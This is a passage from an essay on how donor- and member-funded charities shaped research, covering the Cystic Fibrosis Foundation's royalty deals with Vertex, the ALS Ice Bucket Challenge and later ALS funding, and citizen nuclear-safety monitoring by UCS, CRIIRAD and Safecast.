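A steering committee with voting members from Aurora and the foundation had to approve each milestone, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. Aurora would show the foundation and its chemistry advisers the structure of a possible lead, but did not have to release the chemical until the foundation had paid. The milestones gave Aurora a reason to finish each step and the foundation regular evidence of progress, though the foundation still carried most of the early risk.

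This arrangement gave the foundation more influence over day-to-day research than a charity usually has over a university laboratory. Under the 2004 agreement, Vertex needed the foundation's consent to decide whether potentiators or correctors would get most of the money. According to a later contract between Vertex and CFFT, the foundation's drug-development affiliate, the two parties chose potentiators in 2005 and selected VX-770 for development.

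VX-770, now called ivacaftor and sold as Kalydeco, at first helped only about 4 per cent of patients. Nearly 90 per cent of American patients had at least one copy of F508del, so most of the families who raised money for the foundation had a stronger interest in correctors. The foundation kept work on correctors going with separate payments from January 2006. Like the AFM families who paid for genome maps, these families supported a drug that would help other people's children first.

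American regulators approved ivacaftor in January 2012 after a review of only three months. Vertex priced it at $294,000 a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Tale of Two Drugs* (2013). By the end of 2019, regulators had also approved three combination drugs, including Trikafta, that treat the most common mutation.

### The royalty sales

Vertex kept the right to develop and sell the drugs and agreed to pay the foundation's affiliate royalties on them. The rate was roughly 10 per cent, according to Xconomy's *Rethinking Venture Philanthropy After the Kalydeco Windfall*. The foundation later sold its royalties to Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion, which Fidler, in *CF Foundation Cashes Out on Kalydeco in $3.3B Sale to Royalty Pharma*, calls the largest purchase of drug royalties to date.

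The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation sold royalty rights more than once. Knight Science Journalism, summarising a 2013 investigation by the reporter John Fauber, describes a sale for $150 million, half of which the foundation immediately gave to Vertex for more research. The foundation must have kept substantial rights after that sale, because on 19 November 2014 it announced that it had sold rights to Royalty Pharma, an investment company, for $3.3 billion (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, 2014).

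Ivacaftor alone could not justify what Royalty Pharma paid. About 1,100 Americans were taking it, at a list price that had risen to $311,000 a year, so a 10 per cent royalty on American sales would have come to about $34 million a year. Royalty Pharma was mostly betting on drugs that regulators had not yet approved. It took over the risk that those drugs would fail, and the foundation gave up most of what it would have earned if they sold well.

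The foundation kept a smaller interest. It would receive half of the royalties if Vertex's annual sales passed $5.8 billion, according to ChemDiv's *Royalty Pharma tops its record-setting $3.3B deal with CF Foundation*. As sales approached that level in November 2020, Royalty Pharma bought this interest too, for $575 million plus a possible $75 million more (Royalty Pharma, 2020).

WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* puts the foundation's total investment in Vertex at $150 million, so the 2014 sale alone returned 22 times that amount. Other charities cannot count on a similar return. The foundation has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on drug discovery overall, and no other charity's investment had paid out on this scale.

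### The dispute over prices

Ezekiel Emanuel, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told WHYY that the foundation's windfall came from a "successful drug priced at a very high price". He said that families with cystic fibrosis, including some who had donated to the foundation, bore that cost. Truthout argued that the foundation had an incentive to keep prices high and no obligation to spend the proceeds in patients' interest.

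Beall replied that he was worried about the price too, but that neither he nor the foundation had any say in it. "No one's profiting here," he said, explaining that the money would go back to patients. When Fauber asked why the foundation hadn't made Vertex promise an affordable price, Beall answered, "That would have been a deal-breaker."

He was probably right about the 2000 contract, because a charity that had heard back from only two companies was in no position to set conditions. His answer is less convincing for April 2011. By then Vertex had successful results from ivacaftor's final trials and good commercial reasons to continue, and the foundation was offering up to $75 million more. It could at least have asked for limits on the price of the next drugs. Vertex might have refused, but the delay would have harmed patients less than losing the only serious programme would have in 2000.

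The royalty did little to raise the price. If the foundation had given up a 10 per cent royalty and Vertex had passed on the whole saving, ivacaftor would still have cost about $280,000 a year. Truthout's claim about obligations is also too strong, since American law requires a charity to spend its money on its charitable purposes.

Most American patients did not pay the list price. WHYY interviewed a 27-year-old who paid $15 a month, because his employer's insurance covered most of the cost and Vertex covered his deductible. Vertex also gave the drug free to uninsured people with incomes below $150,000. The money came mainly from people who paid insurance premiums and taxes, most of whom had no connection with the disease. In other countries, the price could harm patients more directly by delaying access. In England, the health service and Vertex did not agree on a price for Orkambi, the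 first of the combination drugs, until October 2019, about four years after European regulators approved it.

The foundation also refused to help patients pay for ivacaftor, saying that research was a better use of its money. The drug's price supports this view, since $3.3 billion would have covered less than ten years of ivacaftor at list price for the Americans then taking it, and the money would have gone to Vertex.

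Competition may not bring the price down soon. A rival company's drug had no meaningful extra effect when patients took it with Trikafta (Gardner, 2026, *Sionna cystic fibrosis drug fails key trial, removing threat to Vertex*).

### What the financial stake did to public control

The foundation's funding gave it votes on the steering committee and a say in which drugs to develop, but no control over their prices. Donors had even less influence. They could stop giving, but this would not have changed a contract the foundation had already signed.

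The royalty also compromised the foundation as a critic of Vertex. Patients' organisations are often best placed to argue with a company about price, because they can speak for those who need the drug. Until 2014, anything that reduced Vertex's revenue also reduced the value of the foundation's royalties, and the foundation still gained from very high sales through the smaller interest it kept until 2020. Beall may have stayed out of pricing because he thought a fight would slow research, but outsiders could not tell whether the royalty had influenced him. AI safety organisations invite the same doubt when they accept shares in AI companies.

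Fauber found a more specific conflict in the guidelines for treating the disease. Three of the ten people who wrote new guidelines in 2013 worked for the foundation, and four others worked at institutions with grants from it. When one charity funds most of the specialists in a rare disease, it is hard to find experts with no connection to it. But the foundation could have left its own employees off the panel while it had a financial interest in the drug.

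AFM has also moved into investing. At the 2018 congress where Campbell spoke, Serge Braun of AFM listed shares in biotechnology companies and a venture capital fund among its activities, and said that fair pricing was a growing challenge.

### A charity that hardly needs donations

Selling the royalties removed most of the conflict over prices, but it left the foundation with so much money that it could ignore its donors. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Statements of Financial Position* show $4.47 billion in investments at the end of 2023. That year the public gave $101 million, about two-thirds of it through events. The events and other fundraising cost $47 million, or 46 cents per dollar raised, compared with 25p per pound at Cancer Research UK. The remaining $54 million covered about 14 per cent of the foundation's other spending. Its accounts don't include the number of donors, so the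 average gift can't be calculated.

The foundation's finances now depend far more on the stock and bond markets than on its donors. It lost $711 million on its investments in 2022, seven times what the public gave, and gained $461 million in 2023. According to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials*, its unrestricted reserves are about 11 times its 2025 operating budget, so it could carry on for a decade even if every donor left. Its presidents won't have to win back donors every year for a long time, as Basil O'Connor did each January at the March of Dimes.

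People have kept giving anyway. Contributions and event income came to about $96 million in 2024, up from $87 million the year before, measured in nearly the same way, according to figures from Impala's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*. Economists have found that donors can be quick to cut their gifts to charities that seem to have plenty of money, but many of the foundation's donors have a relative or friend with the disease, and local events give them a way to help.

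The foundation depends on patients to share their records with its registry and volunteer for its trials, and its endowment can't replace their participation. If enough patients lost trust in the foundation, it would have little to offer a drug company except money. This gives patients and their families some influence that donors from the wider public don't have.

Because the foundation is independent, it doesn't have to cut grants when it can't hold fundraising events, as Cancer Research UK had to in 2020, and it can pay for research that would be hard to raise money for. In 2023 it spent $318 million on medical programmes, nearly three-quarters of its total spending.

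Much of the foundation's research now aims to help patients whom Vertex's drugs don't help. Those drugs, known as correctors and potentiators, act on a faulty protein, and some patients make almost none of it. In 2019 the foundation announced a $500 million programme to find a treatment for the underlying cause of the disease in every patient. It still invests in companies, and its stakes in those working on cystic fibrosis were worth $86 million at the end of 2023, less than 2 per cent of its assets. It therefore has much less to gain from any one drug's price than it had before 2014.

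Some of the foundation's recent investments support genetic treatments. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Research and care update* (2025) announced up to $11 million for 4D Molecular Therapeutics, which is testing an inhaled gene therapy that might help patients with any mutation. Globes' *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation invests $13m in SpliSense* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of patients in SpliSense's early trial had better lung function. Ride Therapeutics (2026) announced in September that the foundation would provide up to $7.3 million for a way of delivering genetic medicines to the lungs. None of these treatments is on the market yet.

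## The Ice Bucket Challenge and what followed a single surge of donations

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's windfall from a drug was large enough to make its donors almost unnecessary. The ALS Association, another American charity, received $115 million from the public in about eight weeks of 2014, up from $2.8 million in the same period of 2013. It roughly tripled its research spending, but most of the new donors did not give again, and by 2025 its grants had fallen most of the way back to their old level.

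ALS, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, kills the nerve cells that control the muscles. People gradually lose the ability to walk, speak and breathe, and most die within two to five years. About 34,000 Americans were living with it in 2025.

### How the challenge spread

People were already filming themselves being doused with cold water for various causes, including a mayoral campaign, before anyone connected the stunt with ALS. Sohn's *The Ice Bucket Challenge delivers* traces the connection to Chris Kennedy, a Florida golfer who took the challenge in mid-July 2014 because a relative had the disease. Pat Quinn, a young man with ALS, helped pass it on to Pete Frates, a former baseball player in Boston who also had ALS and a large online following. Each participant named others, who had 24 hours to pour the water or give money. More than 17 million people posted videos.

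As written, these rules didn't require anyone who took the ice bath to donate, but some people did both. One likely reason is that friends could see who had answered a nomination, much as neighbours could see a lit porch during the March of Dimes. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, points to a "martyrdom effect", in which people give more when giving involves some pain. It probably also helped that people could associate the disease with Frates and Quinn, whose supporters already knew how to raise money.

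Most participants probably gave nothing. The data company RJMetrics looked at 1,500 videos and found that 26 per cent didn't mention ALS. Of the people in those videos, 5 per cent donated, compared with 25 per cent of those who did mention it. Overall, about one participant in five donated.

The ALS Association's national office received $115 million from the challenge. ABC News' *Chris Johnson seeking revival of Ice Bucket Challenge* (2026) gives estimates of $135 million for all American ALS charities and $220 million worldwide. Sohn's figure of 28 million donors worldwide, which implies an average gift of about $8, is hard to believe because only 17 million people made videos. If a fifth of them gave, there were about 3.4 million donors and the average gift was about $65. Others gave without making a video, so the true average was probably lower.

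### Where the money went

The association planned to spend $77 million of the $115 million on research, according to The Statement (2015). It could start quickly because it already had a list of projects it hadn't been able to afford. CenterWatch's *Ice Bucket Challenge a boon for ALS research* reports that the first $21.7 million went to four genetics projects the association had already chosen, for which other donors had promised matching money. The association then slowed down and asked a group of researchers, care workers and patients where the rest was most needed.

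Scientists still judged the individual proposals. Two or three reviewers score each application, a panel recommends which to fund, and staff make the final choice with a committee of trustees. Donors had no say in these decisions. The ALS Association's *ALS Ice Bucket Challenge Commitments* also lists $8.5 million for local chapters and $2.1 million for credit card fees.

One project on the waiting list was the American branch of Project MinE, an international effort to read the whole genomes of 22,500 people with and without ALS. John Landers of the University of Massachusetts had asked for $1 million in the spring of 2014, and the association liked the idea but couldn't fund it until after the challenge. At $2,000 a genome, $1 million would cover about 500 people, so American donors funded a small part of a $45 million project. In 2016 Landers and his colleagues reported that variants of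 a gene called NEK1 were involved in about 3 per cent of cases. The gene gave researchers a new lead, though no approved ALS drug acts on it.

News reports often exaggerated such results. In 2015 several outlets credited the challenge with a "breakthrough" by Philip Wong of Johns Hopkins University, who had worked out how clumps of a protein called TDP-43 help kill cells. A doctor argued in *Did the Ice Bucket Challenge really lead to ALS research breakthroughs* (KevinMD, 2015) that this was absurd because short bursts of money don't produce breakthroughs. Wong had been studying the protein since 2006 but was stuck, and the new money paid for a graduate student and the genetic analysis that let him make progress again. The donors sped up a project that other funders had supported for years, which is still a good use of a donation.

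### What the RTI evaluation could show

Five years after the challenge, the research institute RTI International assessed the effects of the donations. The ALS Association called RTI independent, but it also wrote in Giving Compass that "we evaluated" the spending "with help from" RTI, so the charity was evaluating its own programme with a contractor.

RTI International's *New Report Quantifies Acceleration of ALS Research Following the Ice Bucket Challenge* lists the data sources: the ALS Association's grant records, federal funding records, results from the funded projects, and a survey of researchers. The association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019) gives the main finding first, that its annual research funding rose by 187 per cent, from about $6 million to $17 million. From 2014 to 2018 the association made 322 grants to 237 scientists, who found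 five genes linked to ALS. Its network of clinics grew from 100 to 156.

Unlike the 187 per cent figure, which describes only the association's own spending, claims about the effect on science need a comparison group. RTI reported that the NIH had since given the association's grantees $415.9 million, half of it as follow-on funding. But the association had picked these scientists because they were good, and many would have won federal grants anyway. The NIH was spending only about $50 million a year on ALS for much of this period, so the total probably includes grants for work on other subjects.

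The survey has a similar problem. Of the researchers who replied, 84 per cent said the association's support had sped up their work quite a bit or very much. But nearly half of those surveyed didn't reply, and those who did had reason to please a charity that might fund them again.

RTI also found that grantees were collaborating more. In 2014, there were 229 pairs of co-authors among 71 scientists, and by 2018 there were 471 pairs among 96. Most of that rise comes from having more scientists, since the share of all possible pairs who had written together only rose from 9 to 10 per cent. A better test would have compared the grantees with applicants who had narrowly missed a grant.

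### AMX0035

The association prefers to support many small, early drug trials. It leaves the last and largest stage, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, to companies and the government. It also funds a consortium of clinics that advises on trial design.

One of the first drugs it funded was AMX0035, from a small company called Amylyx, which received about $2.2 million of the challenge money. In a six-month trial with 137 patients, those on the drug declined a little more slowly than the others, ending about two points higher on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities. A larger trial had begun, but its results were a long way off. Patients' groups pressed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drug without waiting for them.

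The FDA's outside advisers voted 6 to 4 in March 2022 that the evidence was insufficient. In September they voted 7 to 2 in favour, after Amylyx said it would withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed. The FDA approved it that month under the name Relyvrio, and Amylyx priced it at about $158,000 a year. *A decade later* (Camero, 2023) lists it as one of two new treatments developed with money from the challenge. In March 2024 the larger trial, with 664 patients, found no benefit, and Amylyx announced the withdrawal in April.

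The other treatment, Qalsody, is still on the market. It blocks production of a toxic protein in patients with a mutation in the SOD1 gene, who make up about 2 per cent of people with ALS. The FDA approved it conditionally in 2023. Don Cleveland, whose team helped develop it, says the challenge offered quick and flexible money, which researchers seldom get.

### After the surge

Donations had dropped to nearly their old level by September 2014. The ALS Association has published yearly averages for its national office, leaving out the year of the challenge.

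| Yearly average ($ million) | Four years before | Four years after |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20.2 | 28.4 |
| Spending | 17.5 | 35.7 |
| Surplus or deficit | +2.7 | −7.3 |

These figures don't include how many of the 2014 donors gave again, but they give a rough upper limit. Annual income rose by $8.2 million, which is 7 per cent of $115 million. If all of that came from 2014 donors giving the same amount as before, about 7 per cent of them gave in any one year. The real figure was probably lower, because some of the extra income must have come from investing money the association hadn't yet spent.

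Many donors knew little about what they had given to. A later survey, Ipsos' *Going Beyond the Ice Bucket Challenge*, found that slightly more than half of Americans didn't know the challenge was for ALS, and only 5 per cent could name an organisation working on the disease. Van der Linden contrasts the challenge with Movember, in which men grow moustaches every November for men's health. Movember raises less at once but more steadily, and he suspects this is because participants feel they belong to something. The association also had nothing like the monthly payments that help Cancer Research UK plan several years ahead.

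The ALS Association chose to keep spending because it had promised money to clinics and laboratories for years ahead. It said it would run deficits until it reached "a sustainable level of funding". Critics on social media accused it of hoarding the donations because it still had $96 million in net assets in 2017. The criticism was unfair, since laboratories need funders that can keep their promises. Cancer Research UK, for example, had to cut grants it had already awarded when its income fell in 2020.

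The challenge did not lead to a sustainable income. According to Grantable (2026), which compiles tax filings, the association's 2025 filing shows $8.4 million in grants, down 45 per cent in a year. Even if all of that went to research, it would be worth little more after inflation than the $6 million a year from before the challenge. Figures from Impala show that the association owed $2.8 million in grants, down from $9.2 million. It still had net assets of $89.0 million, but could spend only $4.8 million of this freely. In the year to January 2023 it spent $84 million, and at that rate $4.8 million would last about three weeks.

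In 2019 the association called itself the largest private funder of ALS research in the world. Target ALS (2026), a charity built on large gifts from wealthy donors, now claims that title, and its accounts show that it spent $21.0 million on research in 2025. Major donors have therefore funded ALS research for longer than the crowd of small donors did.

The challenge came back briefly in the summer of 2026, when the former American football player Chris Johnson announced that he had ALS and asked people to repeat it. Within days, the ALS Association's *The Ice Bucket Challenge Is Back* (2026) reported that giving had tripled and that many people had given $28 to match Johnson's shirt number. The increase was much smaller than in 2014, when giving rose about fortyfold.

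### The chapters that left

The association used to be a federation, and most of its local chapters were separate charities. In the year to January 2016, chapters supplied $9.1 million of the national office's $21.7 million income. In 2022 and 2023 the association merged many of them into a single national organisation. Others left, and several of them formed a network called ALS United. There is little public explanation of the split, but control over locally raised money was probably part of it, because a chapter that merged would give up its own board and bank account.

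The former chapters have had to rebuild some of what the national office did for them. ALS United Greater New York (2025) pooled money with 11 other members to fund research grants. ALS United Greater Chicago (2025) relies on the scientific committee of the ALS Network, another regional charity, to help choose projects. The ALS Network (2026) also has a committee of people affected by the disease who advise on research, which gives patients a more regular voice than the group the association called together in 2014. But donors to these charities now pay for several sets of offices and appeals for a disease that affects about one American in 10,000.

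### From donations to Congress

Lobbying has raised far more than the challenge did. Brian Wallach, a lawyer diagnosed with ALS in his late thirties, co-founded the patients' group I AM ALS to campaign for federal money and faster access to drugs. In December 2021 Congress passed ACT for ALS. The law funds research and expanded access, which gives unapproved drugs to patients who can't join a trial.

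Federal spending on ALS has grown substantially. The NIH spent $39 million on the disease in 2013, and Camero gives a projection of $220 million for 2024. BriefGlance's *ALS Funding Soars Past $1.6B* describes a recent federal package with $90 million for the act, $145 million for other NIH research, and $80 million through three other agencies. Together, these amounts come to $315 million, almost three times what the association received in 2014.

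The challenge surely helped by making politicians aware of ALS, but most of the growth in NIH spending on the disease came later, when patients were lobbying Congress in an organised way. In 2017, three years after the challenge, that spending was expected to reach only $55 million. Wallach says that I AM ALS has unlocked more than $2 billion. He has an interest in saying so, and the association and other charities lobbied too, but the timing fits his account better than a delayed effect of the videos.

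Patients won renewal of the act this year. The bill cleared Congress on 28 September, according to I AM ALS (2026), and became law on 3 November. Congressman Mike Quigley's *Quigley's Bill Reauthorizing ALS Research Funding Signed into Law* (2026) says the law also requires the FDA to write a new five-year plan for rare diseases of this kind. Congress still has to approve the funding each year.

### Urgency and evidence

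The case for early access is strong. Diagnosis takes 10 to 16 months on average, and trials often accept only people whose symptoms began within the past 18 months. Many patients therefore have only a few months to enrol, and some are diagnosed too late to enrol at all. Patients will probably die before researchers finish testing the drugs now in development, so a warning that a drug might not work means less to them than it would to someone with a milder disease.

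*Rare Diseases* (2026), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that federal agencies awarded $276 million under the act from the 2022 to the 2025 budget year. Of this, $125 million went to five expanded access programmes, which expect to treat about 750 people, roughly 2 per cent of Americans with ALS. That comes to about $167,000 per patient, including the research done with their data. The first patient enrolled an average of 213 days after a grant was awarded. Some clinics took patients in the order they applied, and several people told the auditors that getting a place could depend on personal connections.

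The first of the five drugs, trehalose, cost $18.1 million and had no effect. The NIH didn't have to assess whether a drug was likely to work before awarding a first grant. Patients in these programmes are often sicker than those in trials, and there is no untreated group to compare them with, so the FDA rarely uses the results to decide whether to approve a drug. Some of the people GAO interviewed wanted fewer rules and more places for patients. Others thought the main purpose should be to collect good data, or would have spent the money on finding biomarkers, measurable signs of the disease that could make trials quicker.

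The ALS Association has faced the same argument over its own money. Patients wanted it to pay for access to NurOwn, a stem-cell treatment, or to support a presidential order to release it. The association refused, arguing that most experimental drugs fail and that paying for one would take money from testing others. Instead, it helped fund a $500,000 study of biomarkers in NurOwn patients. NurOwn failed its main trial in 2020, and in 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 1 that the evidence did not show it worked.

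Approving Relyvrio on one small trial gave patients an expensive drug that did nothing for them, but it was fairly safe, and a larger trial already under way settled within two years whether it worked. That seems a reasonable risk with a fatal disease, as long as the larger trial has finished enrolling before the drug goes on sale. Otherwise patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. The FDA should also not have to depend on a company's promise to withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

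The expanded access grants are harder to defend as research spending. They may be worthwhile as care, since patients value the hope and the contact with a clinic, but the $125 million for them was more than the Ice Bucket Challenge raised for the association. The NIH now plans to check whether a drug is progressing towards approval when a programme applies to renew its grant, but it would be better to check before the first patient enrols.

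## Member-funded research on nuclear risk

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, attracted people who wanted someone to check a technology already in use, whereas donors to the ALS Association wanted researchers to find a treatment. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power, regulated it and controlled most research into its safety. UCS challenged the AEC with a few volunteers and about $200,000. Most members joined later, so their gifts, which averaged $33 in 1986, sustained UCS after its best-known work.

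### The problem with emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops because its radioactive material keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency system has about a minute to flood the core before the fuel starts to fail. Engineers had relied on the concrete containment building to hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melted. But in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a meltdown in one of the new, larger reactors might breach the building. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that safety then depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

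In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real one. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break in the cooling system without reaching the core. The model was too crude to show that real systems would fail, but the computer programs engineers had used to design those systems did not predict this result. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet. In June 1971 it issued interim safety criteria, which every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet.

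Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, had brought UCS into a licensing dispute over the Pilgrim reactor near Boston that spring. He worked with two physicists, Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie. Primack and von Hippel's *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974) gives a sympathetic account of their work. The group's first report, in July 1971, scaled up a 1957 AEC study to the much larger reactors then coming into operation and warned that a major release could kill people 75 miles downwind.

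The second report, in October, was more technical. The AEC had assumed in its calculations that the core would keep its shape during an accident. Experimenters at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, had found that fuel rods swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum that the criteria allowed. Swollen rods narrow the channels that emergency water has to flow through. Kendall calculated from the Oak Ridge data that about 85 per cent of the rods might help block 70 to 100 per cent of a channel. A manager at Oak Ridge told the AEC, which had already stopped funding the experiments, that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of their accuracy.

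### What the hearings revealed

One local licensing board told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the criteria, so the AEC held a national hearing to settle the matter. It opened in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. UCS was the technical arm of a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, according to Ford and Kendall (1974). On the other side were the AEC's staff, four reactor manufacturers and eighteen electricity companies. The coalition could cross-examine witnesses, and by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act it obtained internal AEC memos. (Groups campaigning about AI have no equivalent hearing.)

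The memos and testimony showed that many of the government's own experts had similar doubts:

- Morris Rosen, who ran the AEC branch that assessed safety systems, had warned four weeks before the criteria came out that the calculations were not certain enough to justify licensing reactors.
- Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that wrote the criteria, said that if one variable were 20 per cent lower, an approved system might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses put an error of that size within the uncertainty of measurement. The head of the task force disagreed with Lauben but admitted that Lauben understood the question better.
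- An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who had reservations.
- The manager of safety research in Idaho testified that AEC headquarters had stopped his laboratory from discussing openly what its results meant for safety.

Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, defended the criteria but could not name any document he had consulted for part of his written testimony.

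UCS's volunteers read the government's reports, checked the calculations and gave government researchers a chance to say in public what their managers had discouraged them from saying. UCS did no reactor experiments of its own. Kendall told the hearing that the Oak Ridge staff knew more than he did, and that the trouble was "that they are not heard". Speaking up could put their jobs at risk. Rosen lost his post as the hearings began, and the Idaho manager lost his after testifying, though the manager's employer denied that this was a reprisal.

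The AEC issued its final rule in December 1973. Among other changes, it lowered the highest temperature that the metal around the fuel could reach in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. Walker and Wellock, writing for the agency that now regulates reactors, call the revisions "small but important". Kendall had called the staff's version largely "cosmetic". In autumn 1972, without waiting for the outcome, the AEC had told local boards to ignore the cooling question and go ahead with licensing seventeen plants.

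The effect on the AEC was greater. In May 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw. Congress abolished the AEC the following year and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. UCS deserves only part of the credit, because the AEC was also losing public trust over radiation limits, waste heat and its handling of a new environmental law.

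UCS was right that nobody knew whether emergency cooling would work, but it was probably too pessimistic. In larger tests in Idaho from 1978, which used a real nuclear core, the water cooled the fuel better than the official models had predicted. In 1988 the regulator allowed companies to use less cautious calculations.

### Who paid for the Union of Concerned Scientists

Major donors paid for the challenge to the AEC. The Sierra Club, the Audubon Society and other environmental groups paid much of the $200,000, and Ford and Kendall raised a large part of it themselves. Kendall said in Aaserud's interview *Henry Kendall* (1986) that the volunteers at first paid small bills out of their own pockets. As the hearings went on, he said, a few individuals, above all one woman in New York, gave thousands and then tens of thousands of dollars, and several foundations helped.

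UCS began asking the public for money by post in the mid-1970s. By 1986 it was sending out several million letters a year and had 100,000 members and a budget of about $3.5 million. The average gift was $33, so one gift of that size from each member would have covered nearly the whole budget. Members had no vote, and a board chose the subjects and set policy. Fewer than one member in five was a scientist.

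The balance between individuals and foundations has changed since then. The figures below come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ways to Give*, *2021 annual report*, audited *Financial Statements* for the year to September 2024, and *2025 Annual Report*.

| Year | Individuals, including wills | Foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 77% | 21% |
| 2021 | 60% | 34% |
| 2024 | 83% | 17% |
| 2025 | 87% | 13% |

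The 2009 total includes a little investment income. UCS accepts no corporate or government grants, but not all of its individual gifts are small, and it has a society for people who give $1,000 or more. Membership payments and other gifts from living donors came to $26.1 million in 2024, or about $260 for each of its roughly 100,000 members. That is almost three times the 1986 average after inflation. Membership has hardly grown in forty years, so UCS has expanded mainly by raising more from each member, and probably much more from the richest.

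Public concern also affected what UCS worked on. Kendall had always thought nuclear weapons a more important subject than reactor safety, but in the early 1970s he shelved a study of nuclear war because he saw no prospect of a public debate. He tried again in 1977 without much success. UCS returned to the subject in 1981, when many Americans feared a war, and a huge mailing brought in a larger surge of members than the one that followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. UCS's *Science Won't Be Silenced* (2025) has chapters on climate change, nuclear weapons and attacks on federal science, but none on reactor safety.

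### CRIIRAD and Safecast

CRIIRAD, an independent French laboratory, began in 1986 as a regional association in Rhône-Alpes and later covered the whole country. After the Chernobyl accident that April, the French radiation service published regional averages that hid heavier fallout where it had rained, mainly in the east and in Corsica. CRIIRAD later mapped these places by sampling soil, and government scientists eventually published maps showing them too.

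The laboratory measures gamma rays from soil, water, air and living things. Each radioactive substance emits gamma rays at particular energies, so the laboratory can tell reactor caesium apart from natural radioactivity. CRIIRAD also runs air-monitoring stations. Members support the association, but local governments help pay for the stations, which makes the stations vulnerable to funding cuts. The Isère department withdrew its money in 2018. CRIIRAD (2026) reports that it then stopped testing for radioactive iodine gas at two stations and ended monthly laboratory checks of their air filters.

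Safecast began a week after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Its founders appealed on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for money to give volunteers 100 Geiger counters, but none were for sale, according to ASIS International's *Safecast Uses Kickstarter to Fund Citizens' Geiger Counter* (2012). Members fixed a homemade counter to a car and drove around Fukushima. The Japan Times (2018) reports that they found very different radiation levels from one street to the next, differences that the government's city averages did not show. Safecast puts its readings in the public domain, and its map has become the world's largest open set of radiation measurements.

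Safecast has probably benefited more from volunteers' time than from donations. GlobalGiving's *Safecast* lists a continuing appeal that has raised $10,785 in 14 years from 86 donors, about $125 each, none of whom gives monthly. The Knight Foundation, a major donor, supported Safecast's radiation work and paid for its move into measuring air quality.

Safecast co-founder Pieter Franken told AFP, in *'Citizen scientists' track radiation seven years after Fukushima* (2018), that the group's data mostly agreed with official measurements. He isn't neutral, but the claim is plausible. Much of the difference between the two datasets is in their level of detail. Official helicopters flew at 150 metres or higher, and *State-of-the-Art Mobile Radiation Detection Systems for Different Scenarios*, a technical review, notes that this blurred their maps. Safecast's volunteers took measurements at their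 own homes, schools and workplaces.

Normal disagreement between measurements can make a volunteer's reading double the figure on an official map, even if nobody has lied. *Relationship between environmental radiation and radioactivity and childhood thyroid cancer* compared airborne readings with ground readings in Fukushima and found them similar in most places, but in some they differed by about a factor of two, in either direction.

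### Whether worried donors get honest research

People who join a group because they fear a technology may stop paying if its researchers report good news, which gives the group an incentive to avoid reporting it. UCS's surges of members after Three Mile Island and during the arms race show that this incentive exists. Kendall thought UCS had a stronger incentive to be accurate, because opponents searched its reports for mistakes and a single serious blunder could ruin its reputation and drive away the scientists who supported it. By his own count, UCS had made only one or two errors in its history. At the hearings, industry lawyers questioned him for almost two weeks without seriously damaging his case.

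This kind of scrutiny can catch a false number, but it does little about tone or the choice of what to study. Walker and Wellock report that scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of UCS's reservations without endorsing its "alarmist language". *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) reports that UCS and the Sierra Club said the AEC's new study of accident risks seriously underestimated the danger. A 1978 review for the regulator partly supported them, finding that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, but it could not determine whether the true risk was higher or lower than estimated.

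CRIIRAD and Safecast have both published reassuring results. In its monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025, CRIIRAD describes one probe's readings as normal background radiation, except for periods when the probe malfunctioned. CRIIRAD admits that it could not find the cause of the fault. Local governments pay for routine monitoring whether or not it detects anything, so CRIIRAD has less reason to exaggerate there than in an appeal for new members. Safecast's Azby Brown said in a talk that after Fukushima, people distrusted official sources while social media made things look worse (Brown, 2016). Safecast's readings could correct both, and because Safecast publishes its data openly, a donor who wanted alarming results could not easily get it to hide reassuring ones.

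Member-funded research therefore has a better record on measurements than on predictions about accidents. Someone with another instrument can check a radiation reading the same week, but a claim about a rare disaster may go untested for decades.

Experts have not always accepted good measurements. *Residents Rallied to Measure Radiation After Fukushima* (Van Oudheusden, 2020) reports that nuclear researchers are often reluctant to use citizens' data. John Marburger, science adviser to President George W. Bush and a frequent target of UCS, told *Science* that it was hard, "maybe impossible", for a campaigning organisation to be entirely science-based (*Physics Today*, *In profile*, 2009). One remedy is for an outside body to check the methods. The French nuclear regulator, ASNR, inspects CRIIRAD's laboratory and has approved it to measure gamma-emitting substances. But CRIIRAD sends none of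 its results to the national database, where people could easily compare them with official ones.

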